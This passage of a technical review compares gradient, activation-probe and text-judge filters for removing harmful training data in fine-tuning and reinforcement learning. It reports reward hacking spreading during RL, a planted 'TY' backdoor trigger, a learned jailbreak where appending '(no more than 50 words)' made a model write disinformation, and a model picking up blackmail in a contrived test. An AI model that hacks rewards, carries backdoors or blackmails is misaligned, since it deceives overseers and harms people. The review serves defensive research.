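The same arithmetic also causes trouble when hacks are rare. With 10 hacks and 90 honest responses, K-means would split the honest ones, and removing the cluster that contains the hacks would discard half of the honest responses. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the period when hacks were common but not yet dominant, so we don't know how well GRIFT works when hacks first appear.

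### Missing false positive rates

Of these five papers, only *Gradient Immunity* reports a number we can convert directly into a false positive rate, and its score isn't a gradient similarity. Reddy and colleagues report AUCs for insecure code, and attack success rates and ability scores for SafeTulu. *A Snapshot of Influence* reports returns and training times.

Hu and colleagues report safety and task performance, and they plot the scores of harmful and harmless datasets, which overlap only partly. They do not report how many harmless examples GradShield removed, in either the main results or the appendix, although they could have counted them because they mixed the data from labelled sources. The losses of 2 and 3 points on science questions may be a sign of false positives, but each test had only 100 questions.

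Wang and colleagues report F1 scores for GRIFT, but these don't determine the false positive rate. The rate can be roughly estimated from the contents of the clusters. At step 10 on BigMath, 82 percent of the honest cluster and 34 percent of the hacking cluster were honest responses. If the clusters were the same size, removing the hacking cluster would discard 34 of every 116 honest responses, a false positive rate of 29 percent. The high share of honest responses in GRIFT's fine-tuning set doesn't limit the number of false positives, because a filter can produce a clean set while discarding most of the honest responses.

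False positives are harder to count in Tulu 3 because it has no labels for the examples that erode safety. Most of the removed examples look harmless, but only retraining can show whether removing them was a mistake.

### What the filter removed from Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues looked for features that were more common among the examples SafeTulu's filter removed. Within each part of the dataset, they compared the words and two-word phrases in removed and kept examples. For the clearest patterns, they divided the removal rate of examples with the feature by the removal rate of all examples in that part. Multiplying this ratio by the part's removal rate gives the share of examples with the feature that the filter removed.

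| Part of Tulu 3 | Removed overall | Feature | Ratio | Removed with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | 7.9% | Python error report (traceback) | 1.71 | 14% |
| PersonaHub | 9.2% | Request to write a Python function | 1.74 | 16% |
| PersonaHub | 9.2% | Calculus and differential equations | 0.51 | 5% |
| CodeAlpaca | 17.3% | Discussion of software architecture | 1.75 | 30% |
| CodeAlpaca | 17.3% | Response contains runnable code | 0.89 | 15% |
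| GSM8K-style maths | 19.4% | Long repeating decimal | 0.36 | 7% |

In a typical NuminaMath example with a traceback, the model's Python code fails, perhaps because a library is missing, and the model notices the error and continues. The filter kept about 86 percent of these examples, although the ratio of 1.71 could give the impression that they were a main target.

The filter also tended to remove arithmetic problems told as short stories, such as one about a lawmaker sharing resources equally among five community centres. It more often kept problems that set up an equation. One removed conversation contained only the word "hi" and an offer of help.

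Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately. That would fit the greeting and the simple coding tasks, but it fits CodeAlpaca poorly, because there the filter tended to remove long discussions of architecture rather than responses with code.

Length could explain some of the patterns. Removed examples were 33 percent shorter than kept ones in PersonaHub, the source of the finding about Python functions. They were at least 20 percent shorter in 6 of the 11 largest parts for which Reddy and colleagues compared lengths, but 11 percent longer in WildChat. The pattern with tracebacks could have another explanation, because unusual text can produce large gradients and therefore large inner products.

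Reddy and colleagues call these patterns "suggestive rather than established", which seems right because they chose the features after looking at the data, many parts of the dataset showed no clear pattern, and no experiment removed only the examples with a given feature.

Surprisingly, the filter removed 39 percent of WildJailbreak and 41 percent of WildGuardMix, the parts of Tulu 3 meant to teach safety. That is about twice the overall rate. The removed examples include a plain refusal to help share illegal pornography. A refusal like this would seem to make a model safer, so it is the most convincing false positive in the published examples. Gradient scores made the same kind of mistake in the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues. SafeTulu still made models more resistant to attack, so either losing these refusals did little damage or other removals outweighed it.

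### What a false positive costs

Whether a precision of 9 percent is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad example does and how much the model learns from a good one. At the 5 percent threshold in the opening example, the filter removes about ten good examples for each bad one. Only about 1 in 27 of the examples right at the threshold is bad, so lowering the threshold slightly is worthwhile only if removing one bad example justifies losing about 26 good ones.

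Accepting more false positives to catch more bad examples is sometimes worthwhile. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, a small share of hacks in the fine-tuning data led several models to hack heavily. A large dataset also contains many near-duplicates, and removing a random 20 percent of Tulu 3 did not clearly lower any model's average ability.

A filter's mistakes aren't random, though, so they can harm one skill in particular. When Reddy and colleagues used the harmful-minus-safe score of He and colleagues to remove 20 percent of the data, Llama 3.2 1B solved only 23.5 percent of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 31.9 percent after random removal and 32.6 percent with SafeTulu. The three runs varied widely (standard error 4.9 points) and the other models showed no similar drop, so one bad run may have caused it. But a loss like this is easy to miss in an average over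 six tests.

The filter also changes the mix of the data because it removes some kinds of examples more often than others. SafeTulu lost 8 percent of NuminaMath but 32 percent of No Robots, a collection of instructions and answers written by people. In WildChat, the filter removed English conversations at 1.46 times the overall rate and those in other major languages at 0.26 to 0.65 times the overall rate. The ability tests would probably not detect a decline in conversation or creative writing.

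In reinforcement learning, false positives do the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 20 percent of honest successes, independently, and the model attempts each problem eight times. An easy problem with four successes has a 0.2⁴, or about 0.2 percent, chance of losing them all, while a hard problem with only one success has a 20 percent chance of losing it. With no success left and equal rewards for the failures, GRPO gets no training signal from that problem in that round. The lost rollout would have had an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1 for each success on the easy problem. If honest solutions to hard problems are also unusual in ways that trigger the filter, it will remove even more of them, and the model will train mainly on problems it can already solve.

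## How the reference direction goes out of date

A gradient describes the loss at one setting of the parameters. Once training changes the parameters, a stored reference direction describes an earlier model, and the similarity between that direction and a training example's gradient can have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

A two-parameter example shows this. Let a be how strongly a model represents some feature of a prompt, and let b be how much that feature contributes to a harmful response. The harmful response has loss ½(ab − 1)², so its gradient is ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). Training on an example with loss ½(a − 2)² only strengthens the feature. Between two checkpoints, other training data moves b from −0.5 to 0.5.

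| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gradient of the training example | (−1.5, 0) | (−1.5, 0) |
| Gradient of the harmful response | (0.63, −0.63) | (−0.38, −0.38) |
| Cosine with the current reference | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cosine with the reference from checkpoint 1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

At checkpoint 1, a training step on the example, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises the loss on the harmful response from 0.78 to 0.88. At checkpoint 2, the same step lowers it from 0.28 to 0.23. A filter that still used the reference direction from checkpoint 1 would keep the example, although training on it now makes the harmful response more likely. The example's own gradient is the same at both checkpoints here. In a real model it would change too, so an offline filter's scores depend on two sets of gradients that go out of date.

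### Influence that changes sign during training

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) predict such reversals when a network learns in stages. They measure influence by making small random changes to the parameters around a checkpoint and recording how the losses on two examples vary together. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, giving one example more weight in training should lower the loss on the other.

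Suppose the model is passing from an old solution U to a new solution V, and their probabilities are π_U and π_V. The covariance of the two losses then splits into two parts:

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) = average covariance within each solution + π_U · π_V · dᵢ · dⱼ,

where dᵢ and dⱼ are the differences in each example's average loss between U and V. If both differences are 2, the last term is 0.36 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 when they are equal. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, especially between examples whose losses change most. If the new solution lowers one loss and raises the other, the last term is negative and can reverse the sign of the influence.

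Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns 15 features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The network separates animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early on, training on the dog helps the network learn about the sparrow, since both are animals, but it hinders that learning later, when the network is learning how mammals and birds differ.

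Retraining without the dog gave similar curves. Lee and colleagues also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time. Removing it around epoch 3,000 hurt learning about the cat the most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. They chose the settings for their influence estimate that best matched retraining, so the close match between the two is partly a result of that choice. The retraining results don't depend on it.

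They found reversals in language models too. In a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, influence between opening and closing brackets was positive very early in training but soon turned negative as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence among tokens that repeat an earlier pattern grew from about step 128 for some 30,000 steps, then declined.

In a separate experiment, they trained a 3-million-parameter model several times from the same starting point and with the same data order, each time giving repeated patterns four times the usual weight during a different 500-step window. Extra weight in early windows delayed or disrupted the mechanism that copies such patterns. In windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000, it made the mechanism form by about step 5,000 instead of 7,000.

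These models were tiny and trained from scratch, and none of the behaviours were harmful. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model may not involve such sharp stages. But the results are a good reason to be careful with methods like TracIn, which add up an example's scores from several checkpoints. An example that scores +3 at one checkpoint and −3 at another totals 0. That may be a fair summary if the model trained on the example at both points. In a single pass through the data, the model sees the example only once, so only the score at that step matters.

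### The same texts before and after misalignment

Reddy and colleagues ran a more direct test for harmful data. They computed gradients for the same texts on models before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, so only the parameters changed. The table gives the AUC for separating insecure from secure code by similarity to harmful answers.

| Model used for gradients | Source of the harmful answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
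|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |

Before fine-tuning, all four results were fairly close to chance. Fine-tuning produced a strong signal in Mistral, though part of it may come from having trained on the insecure code. A filter that used the reversed scores in the last row would have removed mostly secure code.

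A larger scoring model didn't solve the problem. Among Qwen coding models that had not been trained on the insecure code, the 14-billion-parameter model had the highest AUC, at only 0.590, and the 32-billion-parameter model had a lower one.

A reference can therefore be taken too early in training as well as too long ago. Taking it early is a bigger problem for some kinds of harm than for others, since SafeTulu's scores came from a small model before fine-tuning and still worked for other model families.

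One solution is to fine-tune a trial copy of the model on the suspect data, score the data with that copy, and then train the original model on the examples that pass the filter. Paulo and colleagues did this with bad career advice. The method requires an extra training run.

### Following a record's effect across rounds

In reinforcement learning, the data change along with the parameters. IIF handles this by taking a new reference at the start of every round, but its scores still predict only the immediate effect of a record. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the effect after several rounds. Their target is a leave-one-out effect:

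RL-LOO(z) = f(θ₋z) − f(θ).

Here θ is the policy's parameters after the last round. To get θ₋z, you would remove one use of record z from one update and replay everything that followed, including the different rollouts the altered policy would collect. The function f is the negative of the estimated expected return, so a negative value means removing the record improves the policy.

Replaying training for every record would take far too long, so they developed an estimate called RL-IF. It follows the small change in the parameters, Δ, that the removal causes. With learning rate η and batch size b, the change starts as (η/b)·g_z, the part of the step that no longer happens. Each later update transforms it:

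Δ_new = (I − ηH)·Δ_old + B·Δ_start, where B = −(η/b) Σₓ gₓsₓᵀ.

The first term is the optimization effect. The parameters have shifted, so later gradients differ, and the batch-averaged Hessian H describes how they change. The second term is the sampling effect. The altered policy acts differently, so it collects different records in later rounds. Δ_start is the change in the parameters at the start of the current round, gₓ is the gradient of record x in the batch, and sₓ is the gradient of the log-probability of its action. B is zero during the round that contains z, because the policy has already collected that round's data. The final score is the inner product of Δ with the gradient of f.

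A small example without the sampling effect shows how the sign can change. Suppose η is 0.1, H has rows (3, 2) and (2, 2), and the gradient of f is (1, 2).

| Later updates | Δ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| 1 | (−0.70, 0.20) | −0.30 |
| 2 | (−0.53, 0.30) | 0.07 |
| 5 | (−0.33, 0.36) | 0.40 |

A filter based only on the immediate effect would drop this record, but the score after two more updates shows that the record improves the policy.

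In LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, Liu and colleagues found cases where a record's immediate and longer-term effects differed. In one, an action that steadied the craft looked harmful at first but improved the policy over a longer horizon. Scores based on immediate effects also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

RL-IF starts with the gradient of f at the end and works backwards through the stored updates. This gives the scores of all the records in one pass, without tracking a separate Δ for each.

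To check the scores, the researchers removed 100 random groups of 4,096 records, retrained over two rounds and let the altered policies collect new data. They repeated the retraining 32 times for each group to average out randomness. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a simulated runner.

| Score | Ant | HalfCheetah |
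|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF is clearly better than TracIn on Ant and moderately better on HalfCheetah. Even so, a correlation of about 0.2 accounts for less than 5 percent of the variation in the rankings.

The sampling effect made no difference in the two robot tasks, but it did in FrozenLake, where scores from the full version of RL-IF had a correlation of 0.69 with the effect of removing single records. The correlation was 0.54 for TracIn and 0.46 for RL-IF without the sampling effect. These last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the difference between them could be due to chance. FrozenLake used a learning rate 50 times as high as the robot tasks, and its loss was much less curved.

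The sampling effect could matter a lot for reward hacking. Once training rewards a hack, the model uses it more often, and each success reinforces it further. Liu and colleagues did not test reward hacking, and they leave open when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

### Training ahead and going back

Liu and colleagues built a filter called RINSE on the version of RL-IF without the sampling effect. It works in windows of up to five rounds:

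1. Train normally through the window, stopping early if the average return falls.
2. Collect new rollouts with the policy at the end of the window and use them as the reference.
3. Score every record in the window and remove a set share, usually 10 percent, taking those with the most negative scores.
4. Return to the parameters from the start of the window and retrain on the remaining records.
5. Start the next window from the retrained policy.

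RINSE scores records after a trial run but before the updates that the final policy keeps. The retraining collects no new rollouts, so its records come from policies that differ somewhat from the one being trained. A penalty keeps each update small to limit this mismatch. Longer windows make the mismatch worse, and on Ant and HalfCheetah the benefit levelled off at four or five rounds.

The researchers also tested older references on these two tasks. One version took both the policy and its rollouts from the start of the window, much as IIF does. Another used the policy from the end of the window but included rollouts from earlier policies. Both finished with a lower average return than the version with a new policy and new rollouts.

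Across six control tasks, RINSE needed an average of 42.8 percent fewer rollouts than standard training to reach the same performance. On Ant, RINSE raised the peak return from 734 to 1,643, compared with 862 for IIF, although RINSE's runs varied widely.

The time savings were smaller, because scoring and retraining added 62 to 128 percent to the time per round. RINSE reached the target performance in about a third less time than standard training on HalfCheetah and BipedalWalker, but took 3 percent longer on Ant and 16 percent longer on FrozenLake.

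Liu and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo to write less toxic text, with windows of two rounds. Each RINSE step took about 1.5 times as long as a standard step, but RINSE still reached standard training's best toxicity level more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. They measured toxicity on different prompts with a separate classifier. At the same toxicity level, the text was no less fluent. IIF removed only 10 percent of the rollouts here, compared with about half in *A Snapshot of Influence*, so it may not have performed at its best.

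### How often to refresh

*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* measures how quickly stored gradients go out of date during fine-tuning. The experiments compared stored gradients for 10,000 candidate examples with a new reference 40 steps later. The overall ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.952 to 0.991 against a full recomputation. But the top tenth of the ranking from stored gradients missed 10 to 22 percent of the examples that the recomputation placed there. In one setting, the share missed grew from 14 percent after 40 steps to 31 percent after 240.

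Stored gradients went out of date faster early in training. After 80 more steps, those stored at step 40 missed 40 percent of the examples in the top tenth of the ranking, while those stored at step 80 missed 26 percent. A filter removes examples from the top of the ranking, so a high correlation over the whole dataset is a poor guide to how many removals would change.

Refreshing the reference took 107 seconds, while recomputing the gradients of all candidates took 3,936 seconds, so there is little reason to let the reference go out of date. To save time, the method recomputes gradients only for the 30 percent of candidates with the highest old scores. This gave exactly the same top tenth as a full recomputation in all seven settings and cut the time for candidate gradients by a factor of about 3.5.

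A low rank correlation between the old and new scores of the recomputed examples is a sign that partial refreshing may have missed some of the top tenth, and checking it doesn't require recomputing any more examples. Partial refreshing recovered less than 95 percent of the top tenth in 4 of 14 tests, and the correlation was below 0.65 in all four.

These experiments selected useful training data, mostly for maths. A safety filter that recomputed only the same 30 percent of examples would also miss any harmful example with a low old score, even if its gradient had since turned toward the reference. Developers could recompute a small random sample of the other examples to see how often this happens.

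Deng and colleagues derived another warning sign for scores that predict effects many steps ahead. It estimates each score's error without retraining, using only one extra curvature calculation per step. On small image networks, the estimate's rank correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89. They did not report this test for language models.

The table compares four refresh schedules.

| Schedule | Example | Cost | Age of the gradients |
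|---|---|---|---|
| Never | SafeTulu | One scoring pass, 61 minutes on 8 GPUs | From before training |
| At set checkpoints | *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* | 1.9 gradients per example over four checkpoints, instead of 4 | Some from earlier checkpoints |
| Every round | IIF on GPT-Neo | 2 seconds in a 45-second round | From the start of the round |
| Every batch | Ghost products, 16 references per 128 examples | About 12 percent more computation, plus memory | Current |

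Scoring the examples once is often reasonable for a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate. In a longer run, refreshing the reference every few dozen steps adds little compute. Reinforcement learning needs at least one refresh per round, since each round brings new data. Even scores recomputed for every batch predict only the effect of the next step, which can be misleading, as the LunarLander records show.

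### Refreshing on a model that misbehaves

A newer reference isn't always better. In the earlier example with a reference built from the reward, refreshing the reference after hacks outnumbered honest successes raised a hack's score from −1.75 to 2.75, so the filter kept the hacks. With the reference from when hacks were rare, hacks would still have scored −1.75 and honest successes 2.75, assuming the gradients of the responses stayed the same.

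RINSE has the same weakness. Its reference comes from the policy at the end of the window, and Liu and colleagues note that this policy has to be strong enough to be a reliable reference. The early-stopping rule is triggered by a fall in the return, but a spreading hack raises the return. If the policy learned to hack during the window, it would then determine which records to keep.

However, the trial run gives developers a chance to catch the problem. They could test the policy with a trusted check at the end of each window and discard the whole window if the policy cheats. Liu and colleagues did not try this.

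A developer can refresh the gradients more safely by keeping a fixed set of responses that people have checked and recomputing their gradients with the current model. That way, neither the model nor a flawed reward determines what counts as harmful. The results for Mistral suggest that when labels come from an outside source, gradients from a misbehaving model can even be more informative.

Fixed responses have a drawback too, because their gradients shrink as the model learns to produce them. In the two-parameter model at the start of this section, suppose training continues from checkpoint 2 until a and b are both 0.99. The example's cosine with the current reference is still 0.71, but their inner product has fallen from 0.56 to 0.02. A threshold of 0.1, chosen at checkpoint 2, would now let the example through. Developers who refresh an inner-product score therefore also need to reset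 the threshold. Cosine avoids this problem but becomes unreliable once the reference gradient is so small that it is mostly noise.

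## Comparison with text judges and activation probes

In the SafeTulu and GRIFT experiments, gradients made better filters than language models that read the text. In the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, though, the model's activations often found unsafe examples more accurately than gradients did. Activations need no backward pass, and a text judge needs no access to the model at all, so a gradient filter is worth building only if it finds something that they miss. It has three main rivals:

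- **Text judge.** A language model reads each example and rates it against a written description of the unwanted behaviour.
- **Linear probe.** Developers collect responses with and without the behaviour and fit a weight vector w, so that w · h is high for one group and low for the other. Here h is the model's average activation over a response.
- **Trait projection.** Developers subtract the average activation of responses without a trait from that of responses with it. The result is a trait direction v, and the score is v · h.

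A probe and a trait projection both rank examples by an inner product with a fixed direction. They differ only in how developers find the direction.

### From a gradient to a projection

*Concept Influence* shows that a trait projection is a rough version of a gradient score. Let a be the activations at one layer, so that v · a measures how active the trait is. A small training step with learning rate α changes the trait's activation on a test prompt by about

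−α · vᵀMδ, where M = J_test J_trainᵀ.

δ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, so −δ is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Each J is a matrix that gives the effect of every parameter on the activations, for the test prompt or the training example. M therefore describes how a change on the training example carries over to the test prompt. The formula already leaves out the curvature correction, and three more simplifications lead to the projection:

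1. Replace M with the identity matrix. The score becomes −v · δ, which needs no parameter gradients.
2. Replace −δ with the activations for the training answer minus those for the model's own answer to the same prompt. The paper calls this score Projection Difference.
3. Drop the model's own answer. This leaves v · a for the training answer, which the paper calls Vector Filter.

Replacing M is the most drastic of these steps. If only one linear layer changes, M is the identity matrix multiplied by the inner product of the layer's inputs on the two prompts. Suppose a medical example and a maths example push equally hard along the trait direction, but the inner product with the test prompt's input is 0.9 for the medical example and 0 for the maths example. A step on the maths example then leaves the trait unchanged on the test prompt, yet the projection gives both examples the same score.

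Vector Filter leaves out the model's own answer, which causes a different error. If the training answer and the model's own answer both have a trait activation of 5, the model has little to learn from the example. Projection Difference scores the example 0, but Vector Filter scores it 5.

The retraining experiments fit this account fairly well. Projections beat standard influence functions when the fine-tuning data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice and extreme opinions. On maths problems with deliberate mistakes, Vector Filter sometimes completely failed to find the examples that made Qwen 2.5 7B more "evil", and Projection Difference became less reliable than influence functions. For sycophancy, Projection Difference did best on the medical and opinion data. The paper suggests that subtracting the model's own answers helped because the model was somewhat sycophantic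 before fine-tuning.

Vector Filter also worked on real data, the human-written conversations in OASST1, of which 2 to 3 percent are toxic. Training Qwen2 7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data.

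### How much faster projections are

The table gives the time to score 1,000 examples, not counting the curvature estimate that the two gradient methods also need.

| Method | Seconds | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 |
| Projection Difference | 142 | 8.2 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | 1 |

Of the two projections, only Vector Filter is over 20 times faster, because Projection Difference has to generate an answer to every training prompt. The research organisation FAR.AI, which led the work on *Concept Influence*, gives that figure for both in its summary of the paper.

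The comparison also uses a slow kind of gradient score. Skipping the backward pass saves only about two thirds of the computation, so most of the twentyfold gap must come from the curvature correction and the software. Reddy and colleagues' compressed gradients from a small model took only about 31 GPU-seconds per 1,000 examples. The hardware and examples differ, but computing a gradient from a small model can evidently be as fast as computing an activation from a large one.

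### Planted examples with visible harm

Gradients did badly in a test by the group that reported the negative result on influence functions in 2024. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones from Alpaca and fine-tuned three models with LoRA. They scored the data offline with the fine-tuned models, using harmful answers to new requests from the same source as references. The table gives the percentage of the 250 highest-scoring examples that were harmful. A random ranking would give 5%.

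| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 10 | 11 | 23 |
| TracIn | 13 | 21 | 17 |
| TracIn, layers normalised | 19 | 24 | 23 |
| LESS | 24 | 29 | 24 |
| RepT | 99 | 97 | 99 |

RepT, short for representation gradient tracing, is the paper's own method. It joins the activation at the last token of the prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, both taken from the same layer. The score is the cosine similarity between the joined vectors of a training example and a reference. RepT needs a backward pass but doesn't compute gradients for the parameters.

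Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to the inner product's bias toward short responses. This bias can't be the whole explanation, because LESS uses the cosine and still missed at least 70 percent of the harmful examples. RepT may gain more from using only the point where the request ends and the answer begins, so that ordinary tokens don't dilute the signal.

The activation method may also have had an easy task. Harmful requests look different from Alpaca's instructions, and the activation at the end of the prompt probably reflects that difference whatever the answer says. A refusal of the same request could then score almost as high as a harmful answer. Li and colleagues added no refusals, which had hurt the activation method in the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues.

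They also planted a backdoor by putting "TY" in front of 250 prompts and changing the sentiment of the answers. RepT's precision was at least 99.7 percent, while no gradient method exceeded 8 percent. The trigger is in the prompt, so it can again be detected from the activation, though a person reading the prompt might mistake it for a typo.

With LoRA, RepT has little speed advantage over LESS. It took 0.37 hours on Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.56 for LESS, and was slightly slower than LESS on Llama 2 70B. When all the parameters of the 7B model were trainable, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140.

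A filter has to find the planted examples, and removing them has to change how the retrained model behaves. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee tested both. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method scored the whole mixture offline, and they removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples before retraining the model. The gradient method was EK-FAC, a refined version of K-FAC, and the text judge was Gemini 3 Flash. The activation method measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on each document and compared this with the shift on prompts that elicit the behaviour.

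| Removal method | Misaligned answers | Risky advice removed | Ordinary examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.72% | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 13.94% | 3,019 | 2,981 |
| EK-FAC | 12.15% | 4,249 | 1,751 |
| Activation shift | 6.14% | 4,058 | 1,942 |
| Linear probe | 2.65% | 4,583 | 1,417 |
| Text judge | 0.00% | 5,837 | 163 |

With about 800 answers per model, EK-FAC's lead over random removal is within sampling error. EK-FAC removed 191 more pieces of risky advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. This counts somewhat against the idea that gradients identify the examples with the greatest effect, which Paulo and colleagues supported with their tests on bad career advice.

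The judge's success is less surprising, because half the data was bad and half was removed, so accurate labels were enough to remove nearly all the bad advice.

### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, provides a more realistic test. It studies a flaw in OLMo 2 7B that appeared during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request but complied 95 percent of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)".

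To build the probe, the researchers found 150 prompts on which only the later model complied. They fed both models' responses through the earlier model and averaged the differences in activation. They then represented each training pair by the activation of the accepted response minus that of the rejected one, and ranked the pairs by cosine with the probe. This is close to Projection Difference, with the rejected response in place of the model's own answer. The method is offline and needs a complete DPO run first, because the probe is built from the later model's responses.

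The highest-ranked pairs mostly contain a crude or harmful request with detailed instructions on style, where the accepted response complies and the rejected one refuses. The researchers tried three changes to the data, each followed by a new DPO run from the earlier model:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs (8% of the data) | 63% |
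| Swap accepted and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Removing the four models could discard too much data, about 37 percent of the pairs if all 20 models appeared equally often. Swapping the responses slightly lowered the model's maths score. Removing the top 30,000 pairs did not harm maths or instruction following, though the model refused slightly more harmless requests, according to an appendix.

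With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe did better than both a version of LESS adapted to DPO and a GPT-5-mini judge that rated each response's toxicity. With the smallest number removed, the judge and LESS both did better than the probe. A developer who can remove only a few thousand pairs might therefore prefer one of them.

Goodfire puts the cost of ranking the dataset at about $30 for the probe, $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. The $30 doesn't include building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers tried 8,000 candidates with and without the extra instruction, sampled 100 responses from each model each time, and had GPT-5-mini score all 3.2 million responses. The judge's ranking covered only about 756,000, so at the same price per response the search would cost roughly $2,100. LESS used the same 150 prompts as its reference, so the probe is still cheaper than LESS, but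 the judge is probably the cheapest of the three for a single behaviour.

### Behaviours without a small set of causes

Rosser and Lee built their mixture of risky advice and ordinary conversations only to check that their methods worked. When they then applied the methods to real data, they saw almost no effect.

They began with OLMo 3 7B as it was before fine-tuning and trained it with LoRA on 25,000 documents, a 1 percent sample of its real fine-tuning data. They picked seven behaviours that became more common after this training:

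- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- leaning toward the Chinese government's views
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the documents with the judge, a probe, activation methods and EK-FAC. They removed the top 10 percent, and in a second round the top 25 percent, then retrained and scored the answers to 100 questions. Filtering had a clear effect only on refusal, where the probe and the judge worked best. For the other behaviours, targeted removal generally did no better than removing the same number of documents at random. Filtering with a probe did seem to reduce talk of ethical frameworks, but the model in that test had hardly learned to act as an assistant.

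Removing 2,500 documents by any of the methods did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often, even though only about 50 documents, fewer than 0.2 percent, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Deleting every bold marker from the training data also didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

Training on only coding problems or only reasoning problems still brought out most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee therefore suspect that the model had already learned them as part of an assistant character, since its earlier training included Tulu 3. They also suspect that almost any fine-tuning data brings out this character. If any 5,000 of the 25,000 documents are enough to bring it out, removing a quarter of the documents has no effect, however good the ranking is.

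The results for refusal were different and fit this explanation. Training only on code did not increase refusal, and adding the documents that the judge or probe had ranked highest brought it back. The habit of validating feelings fits less well, because the model seemed to learn it in fine-tuning too, yet filtering still failed. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, when the researchers started from an earlier checkpoint that had seen less assistant-like text.

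The judge may also have had poor instructions. It was prompted to ignore the topic and look for signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical acceptance, which have little to do with bold text. Poor instructions would not explain why the probe and EK-FAC also failed.

Readers disputed the title in the comments. One called it mildly misleading, and the reply conceded that the work isn't relevant to pretraining. Filtering has worked in pretraining, however. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 percent relative to a random baseline, and the models kept their useful abilities. Unlike a tone of voice, knowledge of weapons has to come from particular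 documents.

Another reader quickly tried to replicate the bold-text experiment and found that removing the markers did help if it covered the right documents. The model in the replication used bold text in 69 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, compared with 29 percent in the post. The reader warned that the replication could have subtle errors, so the bold-text result is still unsettled.

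Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026) finds the same pattern in a different model. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 10,000 prompts with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash picked up two of the teacher model's habits, doubting that the year was 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Replacing the answers to the 734 prompts that involved dates with answers from other models removed the doubts about the year, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing the answers to 540 prompts that involved role-play removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect.

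When the researchers dropped the prompts, the model apparently still learned the habit from milder traces of it in the other answers. When they replaced the answers, the model learned something different from the replacements. Google DeepMind concludes that data attribution works well for behaviours that need a few particular examples, and poorly for those that any large enough subset of the data will produce. The two identical examples in the earlier two-parameter model are a small case of the second kind.

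### Why the studies disagree

When harmful examples are planted in a dataset, they usually come from one source and the ordinary examples from another, so a method can succeed by recognising the source. RepT's near-perfect scores and the judge's 97 percent on financial advice come from such mixtures. In OLMo 2's preference data, however, the harmful pairs came from the same process as all the others, and filtering by the best ranking removed about three fifths of the harmful behaviour.

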